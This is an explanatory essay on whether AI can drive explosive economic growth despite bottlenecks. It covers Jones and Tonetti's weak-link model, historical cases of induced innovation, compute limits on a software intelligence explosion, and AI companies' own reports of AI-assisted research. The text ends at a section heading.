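Researchers had a Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for an industry. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that the industry had always needed. They then asked it what percentage of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

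From this Jones and Tonetti infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. They also estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on a new task, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that go into it) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The weak links, the tasks still done by people, would soon have limited how much better machines could raise output.

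This finding supports the chain argument as much as the sceptics' view, because it implies that most productivity growth since 1950 came from removing weak links one after another. But growth did not speed up along the way. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year throughout.

The finding also depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. When machines take over a task, workers can concentrate on the rest. At σ = 0.3, workers who lose 1.7% of their tasks each year become about 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4% more productive, which accounts for all of the 2.3% in the statistics. That leaves nothing for people getting better at their work, so in the model the improvement comes from machines instead. If machines took over tasks only half as fast, concentration would explain about 1.2 points and leave 1.1 for other causes. The minimum lead of machines over people would then drop from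 3.6 points to 0.1, and for the software industry it would become negative.

Changing σ weakens the result less. At σ = 0.1 the minimum lead is 2.2 points, and freezing automation in 1950 would still have reduced productivity growth by at least 57%. In an earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, but this would not reveal a bias that all the answers share.

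### Two futures, and a few tasks that may decide between them

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines faster than they improve people. Machines then become the cheaper choice for more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. This feedback is premise 5 of the chain argument in mathematical form, though setting σ to 0.3 weakens this feedback.

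In the March 2026 version, the first simulation assumes that machines keep improving as they have in private business generally. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.

The second simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so reaching it is a sign that the model no longer applies. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so its dates are for an economy whose growth had already sped up by then.

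Jones and Tonetti run both simulations under three assumptions about the last tasks. In one, machines eventually do everything, and growth explodes. Restrepo also assumes that machines eventually do all bottleneck work, although output in his model cannot outpace compute so dramatically. In another, people always have to do 3% of the tasks, and growth rises for a time, then eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that could need people for at least several decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

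In the historical simulation, these futures look the same for the next 75 years. Someone looking at growth figures in 2060 could not tell whether the last 3% of tasks would ever be automated. A long run of steady, slightly rising growth would therefore be poor evidence for either side of the argument.

The third assumption is that people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Here the outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which is roughly

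Φ = (yearly improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth rate of total output.

Growth explodes if Φ is above one, because each round of automation leads to a larger one, and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one. For the computer industry, Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 4)/3, or about 2. For private business, it is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1, and the full calculation gives 0.95. At that value, growth would climb towards 19% a year, but extremely slowly. An automation rate slightly above 1.7% would push Φ for private business above one. The long-run forecast therefore depends on small differences in the automation rate, a figure that comes from ChatGPT.

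The published figures are also still changing. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the historical simulation's gain by 2060 at 19%, but the March version puts it at 13%. The faster simulation reaches nearly 10% growth by 2040 in the March version and 13% in slides from a talk Charles Jones gave in May. Neither change affects the main result that weak links delay an acceleration by decades even when they do not prevent it, but other modelling choices might. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI's effect on research, describes another recent model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

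### What if the last weak link is not a person?

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of this framework but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the weak links are tasks that people do, and people improve slowly. The blogger predicts that robots will match a typical human at general physical work by about 2030 and argues that σ "ceases to matter once the weak links are no longer human labor".

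Replacing human weak links with machines could raise the limit on growth enormously, but other inputs can be weak links too. If the slowest-growing input is human labour, output per person eventually grows at about half a per cent a year. If it is electricity, and people can expand the supply by 10% a year, output can grow by 10% a year. If all inputs grow at the same rate, output grows at that rate too, regardless of σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. Sustaining growth of 30% a year would require every essential input without a good substitute to grow that fast, and the blogger expects energy to be among the limits after 2030.

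In the "intelligence saturation" model, published by the research institute Brookings, the weak link is physical capacity, which limits the return to intelligence. Jones and Tonetti's formula shows how such a limit works when intelligence and physical capacity each account for half of costs and σ is 0.5. With physical capacity fixed, doubling intelligence raises output by 33%, multiplying it by ten raises output by 82%, and multiplying it by 100 raises output by 98%. No amount of intelligence can raise output by more than 100%. Doubling physical capacity would double the maximum output. Very capable AI would therefore be worth far more in an economy that could also build machines and power stations quickly.

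The forecast for robots is the weakest part of the blogger's case. It relies partly on measurements of how long a task AI can complete, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The blogger claims that the trend in task length will carry over to physical work, but the measurements do not establish that. However, Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they could hardly show any break that AI has caused since.

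### Nobody in the model aims at the bottleneck

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to how Jones and Tonetti's simulations model research. Their model has a single stock of ideas, and each new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, whether or not that task is a bottleneck. Coey expects that in reality "intense economic incentives" would direct research at the bottlenecks, as in premise 4 of the chain argument.

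Coey also suggests adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model, meaning AI systems whose number grows with investment, as Shulman expects. This changes the model less than it seems to, because its machines can already replace people completely in any task they can do cheaply enough. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they multiplied faster than other machines or could do tasks that other machines cannot. The two sides disagree about how soon digital workers will do the tasks that are hardest to automate.

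Another of Coey's suggestions, that people and machines might do bottleneck tasks together, could matter more. In the model, a better machine never makes a worker better at a task the worker still does. But an electrician with an AI assistant might rewire a building in half the time. If people and machines shared the bottleneck tasks this way, those tasks would speed up well before anyone fully automated them, and the improvement of half a per cent a year that Jones and Tonetti assume for people would be too low.

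The objection about aiming research at bottlenecks is harder to assess. Coey offers no rival simulation and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model". Firms also had good reasons to target expensive bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, and Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to those years. Their estimate of how slowly firms automate the last tasks already includes the effect of whatever targeting took place. The objection would change the forecast much only if AI made researchers considerably better at clearing the bottlenecks they target, or put far more research effort into each one than firms could before.

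## Has scarcity drawn forth its own solution in the past?

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. This idea, called induced innovation, is premise 4 of the chain argument. Coey complained that Jones and Tonetti's simulations leave it out.

Later economists found a gap in Hicks's reasoning. A firm wants to cut its total costs, and a dollar saved on a cheap input is worth as much as a dollar saved on an expensive one, so a high price alone gives inventors no reason to focus on the expensive input. Daron Acemoglu addressed this problem in *Directed Technical Change* (2002) by separating two forces. A high price makes inventions that help with a scarce input more valuable. But inventors also earn more when their technology has a large market, which draws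 them towards abundant inputs. Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the inputs.

### Why complements favour the scarce input

An invention that cuts producers' use of an input by 1% saves them about 1% of what they spend on it, so inventors have reason to work on the inputs producers spend most on. In the standard model, when the supply of an input halves, its price relative to other inputs rises by a factor of 2^(1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is 0.5, the price quadruples, relative spending on the input doubles, and research moves towards it. If σ is 2, the price rises by only 41%, relative spending falls by 29%, and research moves away.

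Scarcity attracts research when inputs are complements, which is also when scarcity creates a bottleneck. This supports the chain argument, because if AI made thinking abundant, the best-paid research would be on the inputs that complement thinking.

Induced innovation usually eases such a scarcity without ending it. According to the lecture notes for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth*, it can outweigh the original change in supply only if the elasticity of substitution between inputs, σ, is high enough, and σ is low for complements. In the simplest version of Acemoglu's model, with σ at 0.5, a price that first quadruples ends up at about 2.8 times its original level.

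### American energy after the oil shocks

The oil shocks of the 1970s are a good test, because the price of an essential input rose suddenly. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, studied the American economy from 1949 onwards. They modelled output as made from two inputs, fossil fuel and a bundle of capital and labour, and worked out from yearly prices and quantities how efficiently the economy used each.

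Businesses could hardly replace fuel with anything else within a year. When the price of fuel rose, fuel's share of output rose almost in proportion, which implies an elasticity of substitution close to zero. Hassler and colleagues estimate it at 0.054 with one statistical method and 0.005 with another.

Over decades, the economy adapted much more. Energy efficiency grew by only 0.1% a year between 1949 and 1973, but by 2.54% a year between 1973 and 2009, a rate at which it doubles in about 28 years. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) finds that, across countries, energy-saving technology tended to advance where energy was scarce. It did not advance in the Netherlands, which had plenty of natural gas.

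The American figures measure efficiency indirectly, and factors other than invention could raise them. Because the figures cover only fossil fuel, a switch to nuclear power would look like energy saving. A shift from factories to services would also look like energy saving, although Hassler and colleagues found a similar, somewhat weaker change within manufacturing.

As energy efficiency grew faster, the efficiency of capital and labour grew more slowly. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as research shifting from capital and labour to energy, though the slowdown may have had other causes. They estimate that giving up 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth in the efficiency of capital and labour adds about 1.4 points to growth in energy efficiency. If researchers could not shift their efforts, fuel's share of output would eventually approach 100%. With the shift, it settles at about 7%,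 and consumption keeps growing by about 1.9% a year.

The model assumes a fixed amount of research. AI could add researchers, so that work on energy would no longer take effort from other research. But more researchers would not have removed all of the delay, because many energy savings had to wait until people replaced their cars, furnaces and buildings.

### Fertiliser from the air

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the world faced a wheat shortage. *The Wheat Problem* (Crookes, 1917) reprints the speech and reviews his forecasts. He had calculated that planting all the remaining suitable land, about 100 million acres, would feed the growing number of bread-eaters only until 1931. The alternative was to use nitrogen fertiliser to raise the average yield from 12.7 bushels an acre to 20. That would take another 12 million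 tons of sodium nitrate a year, and he estimated that at this rate the Chilean deposits, the only large source, would last no more than four years.

Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat can use nitrogen only after it has combined with other elements. Crookes proposed using electric arcs to burn nitrogen from the air. He then raised the same worry that sceptics have about the chain argument, that he might be "simply shifting difficulties a little further back". The new difficulty would be getting enough electricity, which he concluded Niagara Falls alone could supply.

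Crookes identified electricity as the next bottleneck but wrongly dismissed it. By his own figures, Niagara could not supply enough. He expected each ton to need 14,000 kilowatt-hours, so 12 million tons a year would take about 19 gigawatts of continuous power. All the water at Niagara could provide perhaps 5 or 6 gigawatts.

Fritz Haber, a German chemist, got round it by combining nitrogen directly with hydrogen to make ammonia, a reaction he began studying in 1904. Ekstrand (1920), in *Award ceremony speech*, his address at Haber's Nobel Prize ceremony, explained that the reaction was too slow at low temperatures and formed very little ammonia at high ones. Haber used a catalyst at about 500°C and raised the pressure to 150 to 200 times that of the atmosphere. High pressure favours ammonia because it takes up less space than the gases that form it.

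Haber's process used about half a kilowatt-hour of electricity per kilogram of ammonia, whereas Crookes's figures imply about 80 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of nitrogen. The gap in total energy use was smaller, because Haber's process also needed hydrogen, which took a lot of coal to make. But countries without large waterfalls could now make their own fertiliser.

Haber had a working laboratory apparatus in 1909, and the chemical company BASF began production in 1913, 15 years after Crookes's speech. If an AI had invented the apparatus on the day of the speech, the factory would still have taken about four years at the pace BASF's engineers worked. The whole process would have been less than four times as fast. AI might also have shortened the engineering, particularly the search for better catalysts, but someone would still have had to build and test equipment that could survive the high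 pressures involved.

Besides high prices, the First World War gave countries a motive to develop synthetic fertiliser. Ekstrand said the war had shown every country the need to produce essential goods at home. In the years just after Crookes's warning, however, farmers met most of the extra demand by planting more land, including Canadian prairie that he had expected them to develop slowly. When he reviewed his forecasts, the world's average yield was still only about 13 bushels an acre. Planting more land was a worse solution than synthetic fertiliser, but it allowed time for synthetic fertiliser to be developed.

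### The wager on metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would not become more expensive. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the bet covered $200 worth of each. If inflation-adjusted prices rose over ten years, Simon would pay the increase, and if they fell, Ehrlich would pay the decrease. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

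Simon may have been lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 bets, with an average return of 10.5%. With 25-year periods he would have won 59.0%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the periods overlap and the data contain only about ten separate decades. The data also end during a commodity boom.

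The result depends on how prices are measured. Human Progress's *Luck or insight* used the hours a production worker would have to work to buy the metals, and Simon won 54.2% of the time. Both measures give a result close to 50%.

Long-run output supports Simon more clearly. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds that prices for the five metals have changed little overall since 1900, even though the world now produces about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. Miners could not have expanded supply that much at roughly constant prices if the metals had been running out.

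Copper output has grown forty-fold since 1900, but that is only about 3% a year. If demand grew at 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, miners would have to achieve the same increase in about 14 years. The history of metals is therefore much stronger evidence that people can keep clearing a bottleneck than that they can clear it as fast as explosive growth would require.

### High prices that attracted no cure

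Cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s, is a kind of scarcity that high prices have not relieved. A string quartet still takes four players as many minutes to perform as it did in Mozart's time. Factory workers have become far more productive and better paid, so orchestras and schools have to raise wages to keep their staff. This makes concerts and lessons more expensive relative to factory goods.

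William Nordhaus tested the idea in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), using data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Relative prices rose in industries where productivity grew slowly, by almost one percentage point for each point that productivity growth lagged. Spending also shifted towards those industries, which lowered the whole economy's yearly productivity growth by roughly half a percentage point.

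Cost disease fits poorly with the theory of induced innovation. Rising prices and a rising share of spending should attract inventors, but these industries had both for half a century and improved little. One reason may be that nobody knew how to automate a conversation or a lesson, whatever the reward. AI might change that, which would relieve some of the scarcities that earlier inventions left behind. Another reason is that some customers want a person's time, which better technology does not make more plentiful.

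### More researchers for the same progress

Even where invention has kept up, it has taken more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures the productivity of research by dividing the growth rate it produces by the number of researchers. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by nearly half. The productivity of research therefore fell by a factor of about 41, halving about every 13 years.

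If ideas become harder to find because people have already found the easier ones, faster progress makes them harder to find sooner. For productivity to grow ten times faster, research effort would have to increase tenfold, plus enough to offset whatever had become harder in the meantime. It would then have to double about every 16 months to sustain that rate. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers might if the compute to run them grew as quickly.

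Past solutions to scarcity came from a growing workforce of researchers. That workforce no longer has to be human, which is a good reason to think AI could keep finding solutions. But if the number of AI researchers stayed fixed, their progress would probably slow, however clever they were.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs that computing was about to make economic growth accelerate sharply. The key question for him was how easily information can replace conventional inputs, such as labour and ordinary machines. He concluded that the singularity, his name for the point where this acceleration begins, was not near.

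A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six of his tests and says that "not near" means not before 2100. One test is whether productivity growth is speeding up, and it was slowing down. Another is whether capital's share of income is heading towards 100%, as it should if machines are replacing people everywhere. Most American income still goes to workers, so capital's share is far below that.

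Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021, before the spread of today's AI systems. Jones and Tonetti's finding that computers' share of income has fallen supports his results. But their historical simulation showed that decades of steady growth cannot rule out a later explosion. Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that computers had not started an explosion by the time he ran them, but much weaker evidence that AI will not start one later.

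### Why the success stories flatter the record

People who argue from history tend to choose shortages that ended, because those make good stories. Such a selection leaves out fusion power, which engineers have worked on since the 1950s without building a commercial power station. It also leaves out failed attempts to solve shortages that did end. Ekstrand mentioned several methods from the first decade of the twentieth century for capturing nitrogen from the air, few of which survived the trial stage. Someone who studied only Haber's method would overestimate the chance that any one attempt would succeed.

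A list of the shortages that still trouble people also misrepresents the record, but in the other direction, because people stop thinking about a shortage once they solve it. Few people today worry about the supply of Chilean nitrate, for example.

A fairer test would use scarcities chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. The Simon-Ehrlich wager comes close, because Ehrlich, the pessimist, picked the metals in advance, but it covers only things that people buy and sell. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on broader trends, such as carbon dioxide in the air and the area of tropical forest, and Simon refused. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak report in *Care to Wager Again?* that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead in the first decade on the indicators that researchers can measure reasonably well.

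Induced innovation helps explain the difference, because it works through prices. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so clean air has no price to attract inventors as it becomes scarcer, unless a government creates one. More capable AI would make solutions cheaper to find, but someone would still have to be willing to pay for them.

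## Can AI research speed itself up without more computing power?

AI research should be one of the easiest cases for the chain argument. Companies pay heavily for progress, an incentive that was missing for clean air, and the AI that the research produces can itself do research. If this worked with a fixed stock of chips, intelligence could become far more abundant before anyone built another chip factory. Researchers call this possibility a software intelligence explosion.

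To speed itself up without more computing power, AI research would have to improve its algorithms, the methods for training and running AI. A better algorithm reaches the same level of ability with less compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. With savings like that, a company can train a more capable AI on the same chips or run more copies of the one it has. Those AIs can then look for the next improvement.

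Whether AI research can speed itself up on the same chips depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling requires twice as much research as the one before, the added researchers offset the added work, and every doubling takes a year. If each requires only 1.6 times as much, each takes 20% less time than the last, and an infinite series of doublings would take five years in total. If each requires 2.5 times as much, each takes 25% longer than the last, and the tenth takes more than seven years.

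### Ideas have to be tested

That calculation leaves out experiments. Testing a better way to train a model means training one, which takes compute. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that now serve a thousand people, each would have a thousandth as much compute to experiment with. The AI researchers would also need some of those chips to run on, leaving fewer for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and research compute, which is how easily one can replace the other. If it is above one, more thinking can make up for missing experiments, and AI research may speed itself up. If it is below one, fixed compute limits the total research effort. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that even a fixed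 number of human researchers would set off an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the firms used far more of it per employee. In the simpler of two versions, compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in the price of labour relative to compute. That gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

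The other version uses the number of experiments a firm can run at the scale of its largest models, instead of raw compute. If a new model takes 100 times as much compute to train as the last one, a firm with 100 times as much research compute can run only as many full-size experiments as before. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

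The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. In both, wages shrank as a share of research spending. The first version uses the price of raw compute, which fell relative to wages, so firms seem to have replaced people with compute. The second uses the price of a full-size experiment, which rose relative to wages because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. By that measure, firms spent a growing share of their money on something whose price was rising, as they would if researchers could not replace it.

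Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, one for each firm and year. If the simple version were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed its σ, but σ changed drastically. Calculating the price of compute another way also lowers the simple version's σ from above one to 0.89.

The frontier version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of full-size experiments, one of the two inputs they compare, never changes in their data. They admit that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. The one-third figure is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took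 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. However, the two sources may define research and training differently.

### Where else can the loop stall?

Cunningham and colleagues add four possible bottlenecks to experimental compute. People may still have to do part of the research, such as judging which problems are worth pursuing. Inference compute, which runs the AI researchers, may be short. Good data may run out. Training compute may also limit progress, because some algorithms pay off only in large models. In the extreme case they describe, capability is

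C = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until someone buys more chips.

One experiment suggests that returns on inference spending diminish quickly. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human contributors have long been working to train faster. Each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so other agents or tasks could produce different ones.

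Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute. That requires the product of three numbers to exceed one:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5, because multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The remaining number, the effect of capability on research productivity, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index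 has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI clearly sped up engineers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce four times as much with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the gain from each point seems to be growing.

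The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which the fourfold gain would exceed. But Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain. If AI only doubled the staff's output, the gain was 4% a point, which is below both thresholds.

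Even a loop that passed the threshold might produce only a brief burst of progress. By Amdahl's law, improving a process that uses half of the compute can at most double total efficiency. AI might also become excellent at optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly score each attempt, but improve more slowly at work that is harder to check. For the chain argument to succeed elsewhere, AI also has to improve at the skills needed to design factories or run medical research.

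### More researchers or more versatile ones?

An AI can improve in capability, by doing more kinds of research task, or in efficiency, by doing the same tasks with less compute. Tadepalli (2026) shows in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that an intelligence explosion on fixed compute needs both.

A hypothetical laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI equal to another 100. If AI becomes able to do nearly every task but needs as much compute as before, the laboratory still has the equivalent of at most 200 researchers, because the same compute is spread over more tasks. If AI instead needs almost no compute but can do only half the tasks, the half left to people limits the laboratory's output. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61, that limit is the work of about 590 researchers.

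In the long run, research accelerates only if

*g*ₑ/*g*ᵣ > 1 and *g*ₕ/((1 − σ)*g*ᵣ) > 1.

Here *g*ₑ is the growth rate of efficiency, *g*ₕ is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only people can do, and *g*ᵣ is the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli puts the first ratio at 1.07 and the second at 3.45. On these figures, efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its ratio is only just high enough to meet the condition.

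The efficiency figure depends on four estimates of algorithmic progress. In the highest, AI becomes about 3.2 times as efficient each year, and in the lowest, it improves by less than 10%. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than everything else combined.

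The capability figure is probably too optimistic. Tadepalli infers it from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and calculates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This assumes that 96 test tasks from METR represent real AI research, but long projects are expensive to turn into tests, so such a collection probably contains too few of them.

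Tadepalli's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues because they ask whether today's AI already contributes enough to sustain an acceleration, while he asks whether recent rates of improvement would eventually produce one. But his model omits experimental compute, so meeting both of his conditions would not remove the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. It also omits the possibilities that AI takes over research completely or becomes much better than people at choosing what to investigate, either of which would make an explosion more likely.

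### What AI companies report about themselves

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from the companies that sell AI. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this evidence depends on "patchy, voluntary releases". Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code and has helped the typical engineer there merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on the number of lines, regardless of their quality.

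Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. AI has become very good at this kind of task, but Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved. That may be why agents did so much worse on NanoGPT, where people had already found many of the easy gains.

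According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that companies have no standard method for measuring this, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

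None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about ten times the speed-up it observes among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a roughly fortyfold speed-up in labour. It is very sceptical of that estimate and guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. Small differences in assumptions can produce a gap this wide. By Amdahl's formula, doubling the pace takes a fortyfold speed-up in labour if labour accounts for 51% of the original time, but only a fivefold one if it accounts for 63%.

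Faster progress would not prove that AI was responsible either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That was before AI agents wrote much of Anthropic's code, and around the time that models began to reason at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress without AI helping with the research.

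### Could small experiments replace large ones?

If experiments are the bottleneck, AI could try to learn more from each unit of compute. It might test ideas on small models, choose its experiments better, or use several small runs to predict the result of a large one.

If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest model predicted results as well as a full-sized one, the same chips could test a thousand times as many ideas. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed gain like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. Research would go faster, perhaps much faster, but then AI researchers would again outnumber the experiments they could run. For research to continue accelerating, AI has to keep shrinking the smallest useful experiment fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

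Choosing experiments better has a similar limit. If one in ten of today's experiments is worth running, an AI that always picked the right one would save nine tenths of the compute, but it could make that saving only once. Current models are still some way from choosing perfectly. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. A separate Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models beat it only about 20% of the time.

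A bigger difficulty is that results from small models can be misleading. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular improvements and extrapolated the results to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. A laboratory that tested ideas only on small models, and ignored how the results changed with size, would have missed most of that progress.

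Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it had teams of AI agents research how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents used only about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

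One reply to this pessimism is that a series of small experiments of increasing size can reveal at least some of the benefits of scale, since Gundlach and colleagues detected them by extrapolating from smaller runs. But they already knew which improvements had succeeded, whereas an AI searching for new ones would not know which would succeed. Cunningham and colleagues offer another reply. They suggest that algorithms may favour large scale because compute has been growing, which gave researchers little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look, as academic laboratories already do. This would be a case of induced innovation, and it is plausible, but nobody knows how much such methods could achieve.

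### What would show that the ways round work?

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, with AI supplying the labour to save money. A cheaper version would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the number of researchers, however, would reveal very little about σ. The table shows how much total research effort grows when AI labour increases and experimental compute stays fixed, assuming each initially accounts for half of spending.

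| Increase in AI labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.46 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2 times | 30 times |

After one doubling, the two cases are hard to tell apart, especially in a field where nobody can measure progress precisely. A useful experiment would have to increase AI labour at least tenfold, which companies may soon be able to do. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

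A company could also record the predictions from its small runs before each large run, then check them against the results. If the small runs kept shrinking relative to the largest model as AI improved, and their predictions stayed accurate, the methods for getting around the computing bottleneck would be working. If the small runs shrank a lot once and then stopped shrinking, AI would have eased the bottleneck without removing it.

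The most direct evidence would be a company whose algorithms improved faster and faster for several years while its compute stayed flat. The industry's record so far cannot provide that evidence, because the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

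## Is AI relieving the shortages of chips and electricity it has caused?

Computing capacity has grown that fast partly because AI companies outbid other buyers for what data centres need. Since 2023 they have run short of processors, memory chips, power equipment, grid connections and, most recently, willing lenders. These shortages are a good test of whether the chain argument holds outside software, because AI caused most of them, ending one is extremely profitable, and AI has become far more capable while they lasted.

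### Did the shortages come one after another?

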